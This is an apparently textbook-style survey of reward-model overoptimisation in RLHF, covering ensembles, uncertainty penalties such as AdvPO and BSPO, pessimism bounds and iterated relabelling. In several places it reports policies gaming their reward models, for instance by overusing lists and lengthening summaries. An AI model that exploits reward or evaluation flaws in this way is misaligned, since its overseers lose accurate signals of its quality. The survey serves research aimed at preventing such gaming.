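Eisenstein and colleagues worked with human preference data and came to a less favourable conclusion. For summarisation, they used reward models of 3 billion parameters to pick the best of 64 responses. Responses picked by an ensemble of five separately pretrained models beat the starting policy's on 90% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of five models from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. The larger reward model was used as the judge for all these comparisons.

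The ensembles in this comparison used the plain mean of their members' scores. Diversity among the members mattered more than the formula for combining their scores. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5% for the separately pretrained ensemble, slightly less than the mean alone. The conservative objectives did slightly better than the mean only with smaller summarisation models, where individual scores were noisier.

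Ensembles also failed to prevent overoptimisation in reinforcement learning. On a dialogue task with the smallest reward models, halving the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the larger model's score for policies trained on a single reward model from 1.03 to −0.35. For policies trained on the separately pretrained ensemble, the score fell much less, from 1.75 to 1.22.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the policies had learned to write. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists, so there was no obvious reason in the labels to favour lists. Yet training against three of the five members individually raised the share of answers with lists to about 50%, as did training against the whole ensemble.

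Summaries showed a similar pattern. Preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but the ensemble-trained policy wrote summaries about twice as long as before and copied longer passages from the source. A policy trained for factual consistency instead wrote short summaries with few numbers, which left less room for factual errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensemble members disagree mostly about close cases. The members can all extend the same pattern, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, to outputs far from the labelled data, and their agreement then looks like certainty.

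The experiments on lists and length used the plain mean, so they don't directly test whether a penalty would have stopped the drift. A penalty could have helped where ensemble members disagreed about how much a list was worth. But if they all gave lists similarly high scores, the penalty would be small.

Differences in design help explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model that judged the policies had also supplied the labels. The only label errors were random flips, which have no pattern for all the ensemble members to learn. Human labels do have patterns, which a reward model can exaggerate. Coste and colleagues also took the compared responses from the starting policy, so the data covered that policy's outputs well when training began. Eisenstein and colleagues used dialogue data with responses from a different model,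 which had 52 billion parameters.

The studies also measured success differently. If a gold reward model scores lists more highly, a policy that writes more lists appears to have improved. Eisenstein and colleagues inspected the responses for such changes and used a judge that was not trained on the preference data. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence at each KL weight, which gave it more time to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

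Simulated labels can't be the whole explanation, because Coste and colleagues' ensembles also overoptimised under PPO without a KL penalty. In both studies, ensembles usually did better than a single reward model but still needed a KL penalty. The studies differ on whether an ensemble with a KL penalty is enough to prevent overoptimisation. For policies trained on human labels, the finding that it isn't enough is the better guide.

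### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble of full reward models requires several large networks in memory during policy training. An ensemble of adapters avoids most of this memory use. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), all members share the network's frozen weights W, and each adds its own product BA of two much smaller matrices. In experiments by Zhai and colleagues, training all five members changed only 1.25% as many parameters as training a full 7-billion-parameter model.

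Adapters on a shared network tend to give similar scores, so Zhai and colleagues added a term to the training loss that encourages them to differ. They stack the members' A matrices into one matrix and reward a high ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). This ratio is a practical proxy for the number of independent directions in the stacked matrix. With five members whose A matrices have r rows each, the ratio is at most √r if the matrices are identical but can reach √(5r) if they are completely different.

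Without this term, the ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly early in training and then no longer separated good responses from overoptimised ones, whereas with it, uncertainty rose gradually as the policy changed. Training on the mean score still caused clear overoptimisation, which the uncertainty penalty removed according to the gold reward model. However, the ensemble members all learned from the same labels on the same frozen network, so they may still make the same mistakes despite having different adapter weights.

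Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do without an ensemble. A reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers e, its last-layer features, and then computes the score as a weighted sum of them. The uncertainty is

U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + Σ e eᵀ

The sum in M runs over all the responses in the preference data, I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant that keeps M invertible, and b scales U. As with the Bayesian linear layer in *RewardUQ*, rare combinations of features make U large. With a single feature of value 1, and λ and b both 1, U is 0.45 if four labelled responses have the feature and 0.01 if 10,000 have it. The inverse of M can be computed once in advance, so estimating U during training takes little compute.

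The formula comes from a theorem that assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves an unspecified constant in the error bound. The formula measures uncertainty about how to weight the features and assumes that the features capture what people care about. In a test with a gold reward model, U rose as the gap between proxy and gold rewards grew. It tracked this gap better than an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models on summarisation, although it had the advantage of a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

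Zhang and colleagues also change how the policy uses the uncertainty. A penalty on each response uses the plausible feature weights that are worst for that response, and these may differ between responses. Their method, AdvPO, finds the single plausible set of weights that gives the policy the lowest average reward relative to a set of reference responses, and trains the policy to do well under those weights. Because one set of weights applies to every response, AdvPO is never more pessimistic than the penalty on each response.

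GPT-4 and human raters compared the resulting policies. Against a three-member ensemble penalty, AdvPO won 43% of comparisons and lost 30.5% on dialogue, and won 77% and lost 20% on summarisation. Much of the summarisation result came from the good reference summaries. AdvPO won 74% and lost 17% against a version that didn't use them. Applying U as an ordinary penalty on each response also beat the ensemble penalty, by 39.5% to 31% on dialogue and 64% to 26% on summarisation.

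### Penalising responses that the labels don't cover

Eisenstein and colleagues suggested measuring how far a response is from the preference data, since the members of an ensemble can agree about responses unlike any in that data. The last-layer estimate measures this distance using features. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Behaviour-Supported Policy Optimisation (BSPO), which measures it token by token.

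BSPO keeps the reward model's original language output alongside its score, and trains the language output to predict the next token in the labelled responses. During policy training, a token counts as supported if the language output gives it a probability above zero. Since a language model gives almost every token some small probability, an implementation needs a cut-off above zero.

PPO uses a value function, which estimates the eventual reward from each point in a response. BSPO keeps the usual target for this function after a token supported by the labelled data, and replaces it with the lowest possible value after an unsupported token. This discourages the policy from producing unsupported tokens without changing the ranking of responses that contain only supported ones. An ensemble penalty can change that ranking because it lowers almost every score.

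Dai and colleagues collected responses produced during RLHF and compared each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs when the new responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.10% when they contained unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during training. With reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising under BSPO, while most of the comparison methods, including ensembles of four, still overoptimised. BSPO also let the policy move further from the starting policy, measured by KL distance, than a KL penalty safely could.

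BSPO is proved to converge to the best supported policy, but only as measured by the reward model's scores. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reward model is sound within the labelled data, and their main experiments used simulated labels.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model itself to give cautious scores, using a method called PET. Without a KL penalty, PPO exploited the ordinary reward model. With the pessimistic one, it found a good policy at a large KL distance, which a KL penalty would have ruled out. The paper concludes that the KL penalty is unnecessary with a pessimistic reward model, whereas Coste and colleagues still needed a small one.

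*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts random network distillation, a technique that trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar inputs, so its error measures novelty. Exploration methods use this error as a bonus, but the paper uses it as a penalty in best-of-n sampling. It proves that this improves on ordinary best-of-n in simplified linear and two-layer networks, under idealised assumptions about training, but says this setting is not meant as a realistic model of language.

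Novelty measures don't depend on disagreement, so they can catch some errors that all members of an ensemble share, such as overrating a kind of response that never appears in the data. But they would probably not have flagged lists in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, where the policy exploited the reward models by using a familiar format far more often. At 8%, roughly 3,500 responses in the reward models' training data would have contained lists, and each token in a list would probably have counted as supported. Methods that rely on ensemble spread, such as the one in the 2026 paper on uncertainty-aware reward discounting, cannot detect an error that all the members make.

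A reward model trained to be pessimistic could in principle go further by lowering its score for any feature whose value the labels don't establish, but it still couldn't determine whether raters would like that feature. Two groups of raters could give identical labels on the old comparisons even though only one group likes long lists. A method that uses only those labels must either block long lists for both groups or allow them for both. None of these methods can correct shared errors, and at best they avoid some of them.

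### What pessimism guarantees

Pessimism has a firm basis in the theory of learning from fixed data. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) states the principle as "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be." This gives the best worst-case guarantee but underrates some good options. The paper also shows that "proximal" methods, which keep the policy close to the behaviour seen in the data, are a special case of uncertainty penalties. The KL penalty is proximal in this sense if the starting policy also produced the labelled responses.

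A short argument shows what the guarantee covers. Suppose that for every response the reward model's error is no larger than its uncertainty u, and that training finds the policy with the highest average of estimated reward minus u. For any other policy π,

true reward of the trained policy ≥ true reward of π − 2 × (average u on π's responses)

The trained policy's true reward is at least as high as its penalised reward, because u is an upper limit on the error. Its penalised reward is at least as high as π's, because training maximises penalised reward. π's penalised reward is at most 2u below its true reward, with one u for the possible error and one for the penalty. Without the penalty, the bound would also include the average uncertainty on the trained policy's own responses, which optimisation tends to increase.

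The bound is useful only if the data cover π's responses well. In that case u is small, and the trained policy is nearly as good as π or better. In the invented example with responses A to D, suppose we leave out D and set u to twice the spread, which is enough to cover the errors in A, B and C. The penalised scores are then 0.8, 0 and −0.5, so the policy chooses A. The bound guarantees a true reward of at least 0.6 when π is A itself, but only −1.8 when π is C, the best response. With D included, the guarantee fails because D's error of 1.4 is far larger than its stated uncertainty of 0.2.

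Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, show that staying close to the starting policy isn't always pessimistic enough. They study DPO and similar methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. When a response appears in only a few comparisons, it can win by chance even if it is worse. They construct cases with three possible responses in which, with a probability of at least about 10%, one lucky win for a poor response leads DPO and several related methods to a clearly worse policy. This can happen even when most of the data concern the best response and the KL distance is small. Their method, POWER, is guaranteed to compete with the best policy that the data cover.

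They also describe the opposite failure, in which a good response that appears in few comparisons can lose them by chance. Training then makes the response less likely, even if the starting policy already produced it often. Ordinary pessimism does not prevent this, because its guarantee compares the trained policy only with policies that the data cover, which may not include the starting policy. Rashidinejad and Tian reduce the damage by gradually adjusting the labels of untrustworthy comparisons so that these comparisons influence training less.

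An uncertainty penalty can steer the policy away from good responses even when it works as intended. Zhai and colleagues noticed that their penalty raised the gold reward but lowered the reward model's own score. They suggest that it may have kept the policy away from unfamiliar responses, both good and bad, and they list excessive caution about good responses close to the training data as a limitation. The lower score alone doesn't establish this, since a policy trained on score minus uncertainty would be expected to score lower anyway. To measure the loss, engineers can have raters compare responses that have a high mean score but a large penalty with the responses that the penalised reward prefers. Each time raters choose the heavily penalised response, the penalty has blocked an improvement.

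## Running rounds of relabelling and retraining

With relabelling, raters judge the unfamiliar responses that an uncertainty penalty would block. Engineers usually collect these labels in large batches, one per round, because retraining the reward model and the policy after every label would be impractical.

### The loop

The loop begins with a supervised policy, meaning one that has learned from demonstrations but not yet from preference labels. A round has seven steps:

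1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the latest policy.
2. Have raters compare the two responses.
3. Merge the new labels with those from earlier rounds.
4. Train a new reward model on the merged labels.
5. Choose the weights from which policy training will start.
6. Train the policy against the new reward model, with a KL penalty.
7. Audit the new policy with fresh labels, then start another round or stop.

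*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares the main options at each step. They sample only from the latest policy, because sampling from earlier ones would mostly repeat comparisons raters have already made. Engineers can also choose pairs whose labels would be more informative, but the basic loop uses whatever pairs the policy produces.

Engineers can pool the labels from every round, keep only the newest batch, or draw an equal share from each round so that the dataset stays the same size. With pooling, each reward model takes more compute to train than the last. At 1,000 labels a round, four rounds of pooling require training on 10,000 examples in total, compared with 4,000 if each reward model trains on only 1,000.

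Wolf and colleagues start every reward model from the same pretrained checkpoint with a new output layer, so a mistake in one round's reward model doesn't pass directly to the next. The policy can train against the newest reward model alone, against the mean or lowest score from all the reward models so far, or against a single model made by averaging their weights.

Policy training can start again from the supervised policy or continue from the previous round's policy. It can also start between the two:

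new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous trained policy

The formula averages the networks' weights, and η sets how much of the previous round's training to keep. If η is 1, training continues from the previous policy.

Engineers also have to decide which policy the KL penalty refers to. If training fully optimises the usual objective, each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times e^(r/τ), where r is its score and τ is the weight of the penalty. With the supervised policy as a permanent reference, only the newest scores count. If the reference moves to the latest policy after each round, the factors multiply, and after K rounds

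policy ∝ supervised policy × e^((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)/τ)

Early mistakes then stay in the sum. In the invented example, the reward model gave response B a score of 1.6 when its true reward was 0.2. If the second round scores B correctly, B's total is still 1.8, whereas two correct rounds would have given 0.4.

A moving reference also weakens the penalty. If the scores don't change, four rounds with τ = 0.2 lead to the same policy as one round with τ = 0.05. Kim, Yun and colleagues show in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) that repeating such rounds eventually concentrates all the probability on the highest-scoring response. They observed a mild form of this in REBEL, an existing method whose win rate on a chat benchmark peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version corrected for the moving reference was still improving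 in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless move the reference each time they retrain the reward model, arguing that the new reward model is most accurate near the latest policy. Their results improved, which suggests the extra freedom can be worth having for a few rounds.

A new reward model also makes PPO's value function out of date, because it has learned to predict the old model's scores. Ackermann and colleagues reset the value function each time. In their single-seed test, retraining the reward model after every 100,000 samples worked better than retraining more often, possibly because the value function is inaccurate just after a reset. They had no new labels, so their test doesn't show how often to retrain when new labels are available.

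The audit in step 7 needn't require extra labels if another round follows. Engineers can measure the reward model's accuracy on the next batch of labels, which covers the new policy's outputs, before adding that batch to the training data. If the rounds reuse the same prompts, engineers should keep some prompts out of reward-model training altogether, because accuracy on familiar prompts may overstate accuracy on new ones. After the last round, they need one more batch of labels, on the final policy's outputs, just for the audit.

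### How the practice developed

Researchers have used rounds of relabelling since RLHF began. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing agents and simulated robots on human comparisons of short video clips. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, but when they collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies.

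Anthropic applied the idea to language models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), updating reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human labels. According to Wolf and colleagues, the aim was to fix reward models that were unreliable for high-scoring responses, which were too rare in the earlier data. Anthropic restarted from the supervised policy each time. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) also describes collecting human comparisons in weekly batches and using the latest chat model to generate responses for the next reward model. Ackermann and colleagues note that Llama 3 also went through several rounds of post-training.

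There is less public evidence about current practice. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), says that developers of production systems rarely stop after one round and keep updating their preference data, evaluation prompts and reward models. It doesn't name a system or say how often developers make these updates.

At least one recent recipe, *Rufus-Air* (2026), skips relabelling. It uses an openly available Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters and no new human labels. The policy trains on its own responses to prompts from an old preference dataset, and the training ignores that dataset's labels. A length penalty guards against the well-known bias towards longer responses. During training, the developers tracked response length and the reward-model score on a separate set of prompts. Neither measure can reveal an error that raises the score without making responses longer.

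### Four rounds under controlled conditions

Wolf and colleagues ran the most detailed test of the loop. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their proxy reward models had 70 million in the main experiments and 160 million in a further set. In each of four rounds, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions for chatbots. Each round of policy training lasted 6,000 PPO steps, with a KL weight of 0.0001, which was small enough that it did little to prevent overoptimisation. They ran eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four. A full four-round run took about 35 hours on a single A100 GPU.

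When the researchers pooled labels and restarted from the supervised policy in each round, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, and the policy reached higher gold scores at a given KL distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round, whichever options the researchers chose.

Pooling all the labels worked best, particularly at KL distances between 50 and 200 nats. Drawing equal shares from each round did slightly better than using only the newest labels. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, but the fourth-round policy's score stayed positive with every method of combining the labels.

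Pooling had an advantage because by the fourth round its reward model had trained on 4,000 labels and the others on 1,000. Part of the benefit may come from passing the threshold of about 2,000 labels that Gao and colleagues observed, although their experiments used different models and data.

The runs that kept only the newest labels are better evidence that labelling current outputs helps. Their fourth-round reward models were trained on 1,000 labels, the same number as in the first round, yet the policies no longer collapsed at high KL distances, so the source of the labels must have mattered as well as their number. However, these runs still used 4,000 labels in total, and the researchers didn't test collecting all 4,000 on the supervised policy's outputs at the start. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much better four rounds are than one batch of 4,000 labels.

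#### Combining reward models from different rounds

Keeping the old reward models was less useful than keeping the old labels. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores of all the models trained so far did no better than using the newest model alone. Averaging the models' weights gave similar results.

Wolf and colleagues also tried the worst-case objective, which uses the lowest score from any round's reward model. An old model can then hold back an improvement that was absent from its training data. For instance, the first-round model was trained only on the supervised policy's responses and may score a new and better kind of response too low.

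This method and the plain average gained the most from larger reward models. With 160-million-parameter reward models, both came close to the results of pooled labels by the fourth round. Wolf and colleagues suggest that combining models works better when each one is more expressive. The study tested only two sizes, both far smaller than the models that laboratories use, so it is hard to know whether the trend continues. Pooling labels is also simpler, because the policy trains against one reward model instead of four.

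#### Recovering from a bad round

Restarting each round from the supervised policy was the most reliable choice. This discards the previous round's policy training, including any bad behaviour it produced, but keeps what the reward model has learned from the labels. But each policy then has to make all its progress within a single round.

Continuing from the previous policy worked badly. Policies that had overoptimised in the first two rounds didn't recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that merged labels in the same way but restarted from the supervised policy improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to falling entropy, meaning the policy's responses had become less varied. A policy that almost always gives the same kind of answer rarely produces a better one for the new reward model to reward.

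Starting from an average of the old and new weights was a reasonable compromise. Gold scores rose steadily across rounds, especially with the larger reward models, but stayed below those of the full restart. Seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover with this method either. Carrying policy training forward therefore requires stopping each round before the policy overoptimises, whereas a full restart allows a later stop.

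#### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores on 2,000 unseen prompts. They first rescaled both sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(p, p′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 × average k(p, g)

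Here p and p′ are two different proxy scores, g and g′ are two different gold scores, and k measures the similarity of two scores, with values close to 1 for nearly equal scores and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two distributions are identical, scores are as similar between the proxy and gold sets as within each set, and the MMD is about zero.

The MMD fell at first, as the policy's outputs came to resemble those in the reward model's training data. It rose again at high KL distances in all four rounds, fastest in the first. Each retrained reward model was thus reliable over a limited range, which the policy could still leave before the round ended.

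A low MMD is limited evidence of a good reward model, because MMD compares the distributions of scores without checking which response received which score. If the gold model scores two responses 1 and 0 and the proxy scores them 0 and 1, the distributions are identical even though the proxy's ranking is wrong. The rescaling also removes any general inflation of the proxy's scores. When labels for individual pairs are available, accuracy on those pairs is a better first check.

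### Why labels on current outputs teach more

New labels can teach the reward model more than old ones because training changes how often a feature appears in the responses being compared. Suppose that 1% of the supervised policy's responses contain worked examples. The reward model learns most directly whether raters like worked examples from pairs in which exactly one response has them. About 2% of pairs (2 × 0.01 × 0.99) meet this condition, so 1,000 labels include about 20 such pairs. If training raises the share of responses with worked examples to 50%, half of all pairs meet it, and 1,000 new labels include about 500.

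The number falls back to 20 once 99% of responses contain worked examples. Labels on current outputs are therefore most informative while the policy's responses still vary. Once nearly all of them follow the same pattern, raters need to compare them with an earlier policy's responses, as in the audit.

Kim and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theory of coverage. They describe each response by a list of features and measure how much the features vary under a given policy. The coverage constant C is the smallest number for which the variation under the ideal policy is at most C times that under the sampling policy, for every combination of features. A large C means the sampling policy rarely produces the contrasts that matter. In the example, the variance of the feature "contains worked examples" is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 under the supervised policy. If the ideal policy includes worked examples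 half the time, the variance is 0.25, and C is about 25.

The theory, which concerns DPO, compares a learner that receives all its labels on the starting policy's responses with one that samples new pairs after each update. To get within a distance ε of the ideal policy's parameters, the two learners need, in order of magnitude,

Labels on the starting policy only: C / ε²

Labels on each new policy: the larger of R² / ε² and C × log(R/ε)

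R limits how far the ideal policy's parameters can be from the starting policy's. For C = 1,000, R = 3 and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 100,000 labels and the second about 3,400. The second number is smaller because poor coverage increases the number of labels needed mainly in the early rounds. Each update brings the policy closer to the ideal one, so the next batch of labels contains more of the useful contrasts.

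Neither formula is a guide to how many labels to buy, because both leave out constants that can be very large. The proof also assumes that the policy has a simple form that can represent the ideal policy exactly, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Even with new rounds, the first batch still needs about C labels, because raters see very few good responses to prefer if the policy almost never produces one.

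The theory offers some help with planning a budget. Under a slightly stronger assumption about how coverage improves, the best schedule starts with large batches while coverage is poor, uses smaller ones in the middle, and ends with a large one for precision. Each update in the theory uses only the newest labels, so the theory also shows that rounds can help without the old ones. In practice there is little reason to discard old labels, since pooling worked well for Wolf and colleagues.

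#### Experiments with new and old pairs

Kim and colleagues tested the prediction on summarisation, using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model to label pairs. They trained one policy for five rounds, with new pairs and labels in each, and another for five passes over the first round's pairs. GPT-5 mini judged the results. Across five runs of each, the policy with new pairs kept improving, while the other stopped improving after its first pass and then got worse.

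On general chat, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model started with a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% against GPT-4 Turbo. Three passes over fixed data raised it to 41.3%. Three rounds with new pairs instead raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, exceeding the final fixed-data result from the second round onward.

The summarisation test gave fresh data an advantage, because the policy with new pairs received five times as many labels. A reward model can easily supply the extra labels, but they would be a lot more work for human raters. The labeller also stayed the same throughout, so the experiments measure how well a policy learns a labeller's preferences, not whether new human labels repair a faulty reward model.

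#### Whether coverage is the whole explanation

A Google DeepMind paper, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), also found a clear advantage for training on the policy's own samples. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap in its experiments. Policies trained on fixed data became better at judging which of two responses was preferable but worse at producing good ones, while policies trained on their own samples showed the opposite pattern.

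DPO can make a policy better at ranking two responses but less likely to produce the preferred one. Suppose a policy gives the preferred response and the rejected one a probability of 30% each, and spreads the other 40% over responses that nobody has compared. DPO's loss on this pair depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so training could change them to 20% and 2%. The policy would then rank the pair much more decisively, but 78% of its output would be unlabelled responses. If training sampled responses from the policy, it would soon draw some of these, and a rater or reward model could mark them down.

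The DeepMind result and the theory of Kim and colleagues are compatible if coverage needs to keep changing with the policy. A fixed dataset can be broad and still provide little information about the responses that a policy drifts towards. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it.

The DeepMind paper's conclusion is about sampling, not relabelling. *Rufus-Air* trains on fresh samples from the current policy but scores them with a reward model that never sees new labels. *Rufus-Air* benefits from fresh sampling but can still exploit the reward model's errors, which only new labels can correct.

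#### Reweighting the old labels instead

If the only problem with old labels were that they cover the wrong mix of responses, changing the mix should work as well as buying new labels. Ackermann and colleagues tried this. They multiply the loss on each labelled pair by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the supervised policy:

weight = [π_now(y⁺) × π_now(y⁻)] / [π_start(y⁺) × π_start(y⁻)]

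With unlimited data, training on the weighted old labels would produce the same reward model as training on new labels for the current policy's outputs. With limited data, a few pairs can receive very large weights and outweigh the rest. If each token in a 100-token response becomes 10% more probable, the whole response becomes nearly 14,000 times more probable.

To avoid this, they cap the ratio at 10 and then raise it to the power of 0.001. This barely changes the weighting, since the largest possible weight is 1.002 and a pair that the current policy is a billion times less likely to produce still gets a weight of 0.98. The method nevertheless beat ordinary PPO on summarisation and chat, with several models and also with GPT-4.1 nano as the labeller.

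Weights this close to 1 help explain why, in the earlier breakdown of the method, moving the KL reference accounted for most of the gain. The rest may come partly from retraining the reward model or resetting the value function. The experiments don't include a version that makes all the other changes but weights every old label equally, which would show how much the weighting contributes.

Each further round of the method raised the win rate by less. On one seed, it went from 68.6% after the second stage of policy training to 71.7%, 74.4% and 74.9% after the next three. Ackermann and colleagues didn't compare the method with collecting new labels, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit of relabelling it captures. The method adds a modest amount of compute. On eight GPUs, calculating the weights and retraining the reward model took 52 minutes, against 169 minutes for each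 stage of policy training. The method is worth trying when new labels are unavailable.

### When retraining reinforces an error

Relabelling lets the policy influence its own reward model, because the policy's outputs become the reward model's training data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this feedback can strengthen the errors it is supposed to correct. In what they call alignment collapse, the policy produces poor responses that score highly, and retraining on those responses makes the reward model worse.

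They treat the loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the policy's outputs. A policy that took this response into account would maximise

effective reward = current score + steering term

The steering term measures how training the reward model on a response would change the policy's overall scores. If raters would mark an overrated response down, labelling it would lower future scores, so the term is negative and discourages the policy from producing that response. Ordinary PPO treats the reward model as fixed and leaves the term out, so the policy keeps producing the overrated response as long as its current score is high.

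Gauthier and colleagues add an approximation of the missing term as a penalty during policy training, a method they call foresighted policy optimisation. They report that it prevents collapse in small simulations and that, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it gives better-aligned responses than the standard loop. The theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit to any set of outputs and nearly reaches it between policy updates. Large neural networks generally don't have a single best fit.

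In the small simulations, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. Suppose raters like longer answers up to 200 words and dislike them beyond that, but the reward model can only learn to favour either longer or shorter answers. From labels on short answers, it learns to favour longer ones, and the policy's answers grow to 400 words. If the next reward model trains only on labels for those answers, it learns to favour shorter ones. The policy then goes back to very short answers, and the loop never settles at 200 words even though every label is correct.

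Pooling the labels would stop these swings, because the reward model would have to fit both sets. It would then have little preference for either length, which is safer but still wrong. Gauthier and colleagues' basic model of the loop doesn't pool labels, and its reward model fits only the current policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues saw no such collapse with pooled labels and restarts, even though their smaller reward models were a hundredth the size of the gold model. But their analysis doesn't guarantee that the loop converges, because a small change in the reward model can lead PPO to a very different policy.

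Engineers can check for this problem by setting aside a few hundred test labels from every round and testing each new reward model on all of them. If accuracy rises on the newest labels but falls on older ones, even though the training data pools every round, the reward model may be too small to fit both. A larger reward model is then likely to help more than another round of labels.

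## Choosing which outputs to label

A round of relabelling produces far more possible comparisons than raters can label. Sixteen responses to one prompt form 120 pairs, and some of those pairs are much more informative to label than others. Exploration means choosing responses for how informative their labels would be, not only for how highly the reward model already scores them. It can add to the predicted reward the same uncertainty estimate that a penalty subtracts.

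### Turning the penalty into a bonus

In the invented example with responses A to D, subtracting the spread from the estimate ranked C last, although it was the best response. Adding the spread instead gives 1.1 for A, 2.4 for B, 1.9 for C and 1.6 for D. B and C therefore go to raters first, and D follows once new labels have corrected the scores of B and C. Researchers call this approach optimism, as opposed to the pessimism of an uncertainty penalty. If an optimistic estimate is wrong, the mistake uses up a few labels.

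Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, showed that one objective can be optimistic or pessimistic without an explicit uncertainty estimate. Their method, VPO, fits a reward function r by minimising

loss on the labels − s × α × J*(r)

J*(r) is the highest value of the usual objective, reward minus KL penalty, that any policy could achieve if r were the true reward. The constant α sets the strength of the term. The sign s is +1 online, when new labels can follow, and −1 offline, when the data are fixed. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, VPO prefers those with a high J*(r) online and a low J*(r) offline.

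The labels resist this pull only on responses that raters have compared. Suppose a policy starts out giving two responses, A and B, half the time each, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. VPO also needs a fixed zero point, since otherwise it could raise J* simply by adding a constant to every score, so let A's reward be 0. If B has won w of its n comparisons with A, the fitted chance that B beats A works out as

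w / (n − α) online, and w / (n + α) offline

With α = 1 and two wins out of four, the fitted chance is 67% online and 40% offline, compared with 50% for an ordinary fit. With 200 wins out of 400, it is 50.1% online and 49.9% offline. In this small example, the policy also ends up producing B with that probability. While evidence is scarce, the online version therefore produces B more often and gathers more evidence about it, whereas the offline version produces B less often.

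VPO trains the policy directly, as DPO does. It sets the reward's zero point by requiring the responses of a "calibration policy" to have an average reward of zero. The extra term pushes the trained policy away from the calibration policy's responses in online training and pulls it towards them in offline training.

The evidence is clearer for the pessimistic, offline version of VPO than for the optimistic, online one. On a multiple-choice science test, DPO's accuracy fell after about 1,000 training steps, while offline VPO's held up. In online summarisation, VPO's win rate fluctuated more than DPO's but ended higher. On a chat benchmark, Mei and colleagues compared three rounds of VPO with DPO results from an earlier paper. VPO's length-adjusted win rate was 22.53% in the first round and 22.15% in the third, while DPO's was 20.53% and 22.19%. On a second benchmark, VPO scored slightly higher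 after three rounds, at 7.61 against 7.46. The optimistic term seems to have given VPO a faster start but little other benefit.

### Selecting among responses the policy has already produced

Many selection rules pick a pair to label from a pool of sampled responses, without changing how the policy is trained. The table splits the earlier estimates for A to D into the scores from each member of a two-member ensemble.

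| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| D | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

#### Random pairs

Labelling random pairs from the policy needs no uncertainty estimate, but it wastes labels on pairs that barely differ. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) give the example of sampled answers to a question about a comment's sentiment. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." teaches the reward model almost nothing, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." teaches it something about the right answer.

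#### Near-ties

Engineers can instead label the pairs with the closest scores. The Bradley-Terry formula offers some support for this, because the information one label gives about the score gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%.

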